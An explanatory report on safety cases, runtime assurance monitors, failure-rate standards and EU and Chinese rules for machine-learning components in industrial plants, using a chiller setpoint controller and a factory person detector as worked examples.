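Safety cases became widely known after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators explain to the regulator why each platform was safe, instead of only following detailed rules. A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format that also shows the assumptions and context each claim depends on.

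For the cooling plant, the top claim might be "With the AI choosing the chilled-water setpoint, the chiller will freeze less than once in 1,000 years." The argument is the multiplication above, and the table lists what the argument needs. The last column gives possible defeaters, facts that would make a claim false or its evidence irrelevant.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
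| The AI asks for dangerously cold water at most once a year | The same controller will behave similarly in similar plants | Three plants ran this version for a year without such a command | The supplier updates the model |
| The temperature interlock works on at least 99 demands in 100 | This device will be as reliable as others of its type | Failure records for the type, and a yearly ice-water test | A technician left it bypassed after the last test |
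| The pressure switch works equally often, even when the interlock has failed | The two devices share no part whose failure would disable both | Wiring inspection, and a test with the interlock disconnected | Both use the same relay |
| The AI cannot change either device | It has no working connection to them | Attempts to write to both from the AI's account failed | A maintenance account gives the AI another route |

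Even this short case is useful because a reader can challenge it row by row. For example, an electrician who knows about the shared relay can see which claim it invalidates. But the table doesn't show that the AI saves energy or keeps the rooms comfortable. Those claims need their own evidence.

The safety case also has to stay true after the AI starts work. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. For a person detector, they suggest raising an alarm if the system misses someone in more than a set number of successive frames, such as five. The chiller's owner could count dangerous setpoints. If these occurred once a year on average, two would fall in the same month by chance only about once in 300 months, so the owner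 should investigate as soon as that happens instead of waiting for the annual total.

### AMLAS and an industrial person detector

The case for the chiller treats the AI as a black box and relies on other equipment to contain its errors. If the AI itself performs the safety function, such as spotting a person near a robot, the case has to cover how developers built and tested it. Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, developed AMLAS for this purpose. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which they illustrate with a car's road-sign detector:

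1. Define the component's role and the dangers it could contribute to, such as missing a stop sign and entering a junction at speed.
2. Translate the car's safety requirements into requirements for the model, for example how often it must recognise a stop sign from a given distance.
3. Specify and check the data for training, validation and testing.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
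5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Check that it still meets the car's safety requirements after integration with the real cameras and brakes.

Each stage has a template for its part of the safety argument, and developers may return to an earlier stage depending on the results. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails in low sun, they may have to change the requirements, collect more data and retrain it.

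AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. It could suit a fixed neural network that predicts humidity in the cooling plant, but Paterson and colleagues did not design it for language models. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) reports that another research group found some of its claims hard to separate. For example, a safety case may need both "sufficiently good" training data and a "sufficiently correct" model. How good the data must be depends on how well the model turns out, so a reviewer can't settle either claim alone.

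A recent industrial project shows how hard it can be to produce numerical safety evidence. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory set-up at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems that imitates a production hall. A robot arm must stop when a person comes near but keep working when an automated vehicle passes. Three ceiling cameras cover the area. The researchers followed the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle instead of AMLAS, but the two have similar steps.

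They derived a limit of fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour from a risk assessment. Their test set had 7,532 labelled appearances of people, many deliberately difficult, and the detector missed 1,897, or about 25%. They proposed combining successive frames, so that the system misses a person only if it fails in all of them. They calculated that nine frames would be enough, because 0.2518⁹ is about 0.000004.

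Kurzidem and colleagues point out that this holds only if the errors are independent, and their examples suggest that they are not. The detector had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with one hidden behind a box. Someone tying a shoe looks much the same for nine frames, so a system that misses the person in the first frame will probably miss them in the rest. The researchers added conventional motion detection as a backup for unusual poses, but it may also miss a person who crouches and keeps still.

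The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine frames with a limit per hour. At 25 frames a second, an hour contains 10,000 such groups. Even if errors were independent, the system would miss a person in the area for all nine frames about 0.04 times an hour, or roughly once a day. Not every miss would cause a collision, but this rate is about 4,000 times the limit. Meeting the limit would take 15 frames, or 0.6 seconds, during which a person walking at the assumed 1.6 metres per second covers almost a metre. The researchers present the project as unfinished and plan further work on mitigation. Their published record is useful because readers can check the calculation and find what is missing.

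### A simple controller that takes over

An interlock usually stops equipment, which can itself be expensive or dangerous. Runtime assurance is gentler. Like the two-controller arrangement that Ammann describes, it uses a monitor that hands control to a simple, verified backup while the plant can still recover. A related system, which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, takes over from the pilot and pulls up if it predicts a collision with the ground.

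The engineers first work out the recoverable set, R, which contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the plant within its limits. With x for the present state, u for the AI's command and Δ for the time until the next check, the monitor allows the command only if

every state the plant could reach from x within time Δ under u is in R.

In the cooling plant, the backup might be a conventional controller that returns the setpoint to 7 °C. Let T_min be the lowest safe water temperature, r the fastest rate at which the water can cool, d the time the backup needs to stop the cooling, and e the largest sensor error. The monitor must then switch no later than

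T_switch = T_min + r(d + Δ) + e.

The boundary is 4.8 °C if the minimum is 3 °C, the temperature can fall by up to 0.5 °C a minute, the backup needs two minutes, the monitor checks every minute and the sensor error is 0.3 °C. Above that boundary, no command from the AI can freeze the chiller, so the engineers have to verify the backup, the monitor and these five numbers instead of a neural network.

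The protection covers only the hazards in the calculation, so a monitor that tracks water temperature will not react to a refrigerant leak. The numbers in the calculation can also be wrong. If a pump slows down, the water may cool faster than 0.5 °C a minute, and the monitor will switch too late. A sensor that reads 2 °C too high would also delay the switch, because the formula allows for an error of only 0.3 °C.

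Sometimes there is no safe state to retreat to. An office can manage for an hour without cooling, but a hospital operating theatre may not, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Even a driverless car that stops in its lane can create a hazard, as the San Francisco power cut showed. The backup must also be able to control the plant in the state the AI leaves it. If the AI has shut down the pumps before the handover, a backup that can only change the setpoint won't restore the flow. Engineers should therefore test handovers from the worst states the monitor allows, not only from normal operation.

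### Target failure rates and UL 4600

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets target failure rates for protective functions. The targets depend on how much a plant relies on the function, and the standard groups them into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Chance of failure per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
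|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

There are two columns because of the problem with frequent demands. The targets apply to the protection, not to the ordinary controller, which is another reason to keep the AI out of the safety function if possible. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

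ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI in safety functions more fully. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn that material into requirements, but Kurzidem and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it was still under development and not yet usable. They found that existing machinery standards apply the same requirements to AI as to other software but give little guidance on meeting them.

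UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is based on the safety case. It focuses on driverless road vehicles, though its framework is more general. According to Wolny and colleagues, its main purpose is to ensure that the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. It sets no required mileage or failure rate, so two companies can follow it and accept quite different levels of risk. In machinery manufacturing, by contrast, Wolny and colleagues found that safety cases are rare, and they knew of no detailed published example for AI in machinery.

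### The European rules

On January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the directive that has governed machine safety since 2009. An outside body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning. That body can examine a sample product, the manufacturer's quality system or each individual machine, according to Locherer and colleagues.

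Lawyers and engineers disagree about what counts as "self-evolving". Wolny and colleagues apply the term only to systems that continue to learn in service, which would exclude a person detector that its developers have frozen. Locherer and colleagues point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act defines the term, and they apply the assessment to machine-learned safety components generally. Even on the narrower reading, a frozen person detector may need an outside assessment if no harmonised standard (one the EU officially recognises) covers it. There may also be too few qualified assessors.

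The AI Act has its own duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation, human oversight and logging. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law has been in force since July 27, 2026, and also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. These must reflect duties such as data governance, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

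As of December 2026, the duties to keep records are as follows:

| Rule | What it requires | Minimum retention | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, safety software | A log of interventions and of software versions uploaded after sale | 5 years after the upload | January 20, 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines with some autonomy | Data on safety-related decisions by software | 1 year after collection | January 20, 2027 |
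| AI Act, high-risk uses such as safety components in water or electricity supply | Automatic logs of events | 6 months | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as lifts | Automatic logs of events | 6 months | August 2, 2028 |

These periods are short for investigating a problem that develops slowly. An owner who wants to compare the AI's decisions in two successive summers needs more than a year of records.

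Many industrial AI systems will not be subject to any of these duties. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" do not count. By that reasoning, an AI that adjusts a chiller to save energy has no safety function, even though a bad setpoint could freeze the chiller. Because the duties would not apply, the owner will have to ask for logs and version records in the contract.

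Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change for leaving workers in a "two-year limbo" and warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The second concern is stronger, because the definition classifies a system by the provider's stated purpose, although the danger depends on what the machine can do. On the first, the postponed duties for products would not have applied until August 2028 even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act's direct rules. The gap will grow only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements.

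Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone, including a machine's owner, takes on the manufacturer's obligations if they modify the machine in a way its maker did not foresee and create a new risk that calls for extra protection. Connecting an AI to an old machine could count as such a modification. The plant's procedure for managing changes is the natural place to check whether it does.

### China's tests of industrial AI

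China has been developing standards and running large practical tests at the same time. In June 2026, it published seven national standards for connecting AI agents, covering areas such as how agents are identified, find one another and use tools. Xinhua (2026) reports that standards for auditing agents are still to come. An identity standard can help identify in a log which agent changed a setpoint, but it provides no evidence that the setpoint was safe.

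The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, tested seven open-source models on three types of robot and seven industrial tasks between September 20 and October 26. It ran 147 tests under the same rules, with 3,234 attempts on real machines, apparently 22 for each combination of model, robot and task. The results are a good basis for comparing models, much better than a simulator score. But a robot that succeeded in all 22 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 13%, so the test can't support a safety claim for a production line.

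Reports from Chinese factories support the same conclusion. Industrial agents have worked in pilot projects in manufacturing, water supply and dyeing but are not yet widely used, according to 冀 (2026), in *5G+工业互联网*. An engineer at a Wuhan software company described sorting and welding robots that recognised 99.96% of items and positioned them to within 1 mm, but every new production line needed extensive tuning on site. The published accuracy therefore applies to lines that specialists have already tuned. Testing is still unsettled, and a Beijing conference in early December included a forum on the reliability of industrial agents, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

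### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop when they have enough to persuade a regulator. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed serious fire risks and left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

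Defenders reply that this was a bad safety case rather than a bad method. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and call them "risk cases" so that authors would think about danger. Another remedy is to list defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, because this obliges the authors to look for them. It works best when someone outside the project writes the list and gets credit for every defeater that holds up.

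Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, but add that the same is true of many engineering methods because experiments are expensive. Their stronger argument is that manufacturers have no adequate checklist to follow, because detailed rules for AI in machinery don't exist yet. Without a written argument, only the people who approved the AI would know the reasons for trusting it, and nobody else could check them.

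Language models could make the paperwork problem worse. Kurzidem and colleagues suggest using them to extract requirements from standards and help describe operating conditions, which would save engineers a lot of tedious work. But the same tools can produce a fluent 300-page safety case in minutes, and reviewing it would take as long as before. Owners can test reviewers the way they test operators, by planting a known flaw. If reviewers miss a shared relay planted in a copy of the chiller's safety case, their signatures on the real one are weak evidence that the chiller's protection is independent.
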